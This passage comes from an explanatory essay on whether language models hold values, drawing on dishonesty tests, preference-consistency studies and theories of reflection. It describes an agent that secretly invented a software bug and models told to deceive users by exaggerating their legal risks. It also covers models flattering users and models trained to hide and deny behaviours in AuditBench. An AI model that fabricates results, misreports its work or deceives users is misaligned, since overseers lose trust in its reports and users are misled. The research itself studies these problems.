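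One test used 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The model had to write a progress report, which a grader scored from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-play instructions that told the model to deceive users, for example by exaggerating their legal risks to earn higher fees. A score of 0 meant refusing and telling the user, and 1 meant promoting the hidden aim.

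Gurnee and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, which finds words a model is disposed to say, to see what had changed inside the model. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the lens's readouts before the model replied. The researchers removed the directions for such words from the hidden states, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second. The table gives the average dishonesty scores.

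| | Invented bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After reflection training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the directions undid most of the improvement in the first test and about half of it in the second. So training the model to talk about honesty had changed representations that also affected its behavior when nobody asked it to reflect. This is strong evidence that what a model would say if asked is linked to what it does, at least after this kind of training.

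The principles came from Anthropic, and the training taught the model to produce them unprompted, so the result isn't evidence that the model had valued honesty all along and needed only to be asked. If the researchers had supplied principles about loyalty to an employer, the same procedure might well have made the model more loyal. In the first test, removing the directions from the original model made no difference, which suggests that those concepts had not been influencing its reports before the training. In the second test, removing them made the original model more deceptive, so some of the concepts were probably already influencing its behavior there.

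To find out what the original model would have endorsed, the researchers would have had to ask it to reflect before the training, without supplying any principles. Its reflections after the training can't show this, because it learned to produce them during that training.

### How stable models' preferences are

A preference that changes whenever someone rewords the question is unlikely to be a value. The evidence on language models is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to fit each model's choices with a single ranking. The rankings fit more capable models better, and those models less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The rankings also stayed similar when the researchers changed the wording or the language. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore,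 Deshpande and Yang (2024) found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia.

Other work suggests that some of this consistency comes from the format. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered political questions differently when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in survey design could greatly alter which cultural values a model seemed to hold.

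These findings are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when a question forces it to choose without having a settled view that carries over to other situations. Someone who must pick a favourite of two paint colours may answer the same way every time without caring about either. The consistency results are evidence that models' choices are not simply random. To show that the choices express values, researchers would need to find the same preferences in tasks where nobody asks about them.

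Context can also override a stated choice. When Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's reply with the option it had rejected, the model usually argued for that option. When they began the reply with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly didn't fit the person described, it argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time and otherwise corrected itself or stopped. By this measure, the model's preferences were much easier to override than its factual answers.

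The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers picked preference questions that a reasonable person could argue either way. The "BUT" in the model's readouts suggests that the original preference may have survived in some form, but if so, it had little influence on what the model wrote.

### What would justify the word "value"

Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, holds that someone desires an outcome if they are ready to do whatever would produce it, supposing their beliefs are correct. By this standard, a model that values honesty should do more than choose "honesty" in a survey. It should admit that it invented a bug even if this means failing its task, and warn a user about a hidden instruction even if the instruction comes from its operator. It should act this way in different languages, in long and short tasks, and when the situation doesn't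 look like a test of honesty.

A tendency that stably influences choices may still be a bad habit rather than a value. A model may flatter users in every conversation, much as a person may constantly interrupt others and wish they didn't. The ideal-reflection theories help distinguish the two by separating tendencies that someone would keep from those they would reject. Researchers can describe a tendency to a language model, give it the relevant facts and ask whether it would keep the tendency, so they don't need to extrapolate its judgement.

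However, the model's answer needs checking. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models that were taught hidden behaviours and often confessed to them when asked directly. Its researchers then trained the models not to confess, so training can produce a denial as well as the behaviour being denied. An endorsement could also be a phrase the model learned from a company's document. The endorsement would be more convincing if the model could say what the value would require it to give up, apply the value to cases unlike those in its training, and decline to endorse other tendencies that training had given it. The model should also act on its conclusion in later tasks that include its reflection but do not ask about it.

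This gives amplified outputs a modest role. In the Seattle example, amplification suggests that post-training may have encouraged flattery. Researchers could show the existing model some of its own flattering replies, explain their effect on users, and ask whether it would want to keep giving them. If it rejected them and then corrected users more often, flattery would be a tendency it had but did not value. If it defended them as kindness, and also put kindness ahead of accuracy in other situations, researchers would have a case for calling kindness one of its values.

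Anyone running the experiment would have to repeat it with the arguments in different orders and from different starting conversations, because Sobel's worry about the order of experiences also applies to models. If a model defends flattery when it reads about kindness first, but rejects it when it reads about honesty first, it may have no single value about flattery for reflection to reveal.
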